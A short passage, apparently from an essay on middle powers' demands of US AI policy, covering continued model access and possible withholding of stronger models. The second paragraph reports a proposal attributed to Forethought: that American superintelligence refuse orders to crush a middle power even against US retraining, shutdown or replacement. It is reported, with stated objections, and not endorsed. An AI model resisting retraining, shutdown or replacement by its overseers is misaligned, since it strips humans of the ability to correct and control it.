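Continued access to AI models is probably the easiest thing for Washington to grant, since American companies want foreign customers. A foreign government would also know immediately if its access stopped. But it couldn't easily tell whether it was getting the best model, because a developer might keep a stronger one for itself or for American agencies.

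At the other extreme, Forethought's most ambitious demand is that American superintelligence refuse any order to crush a middle power, even if the US government tries to retrain it, switch it off or replace it. That would require Washington to hand over military and political power permanently. Forethought concedes that Americans might find this insane, and that verifying it would be like predicting who would win a civil war.
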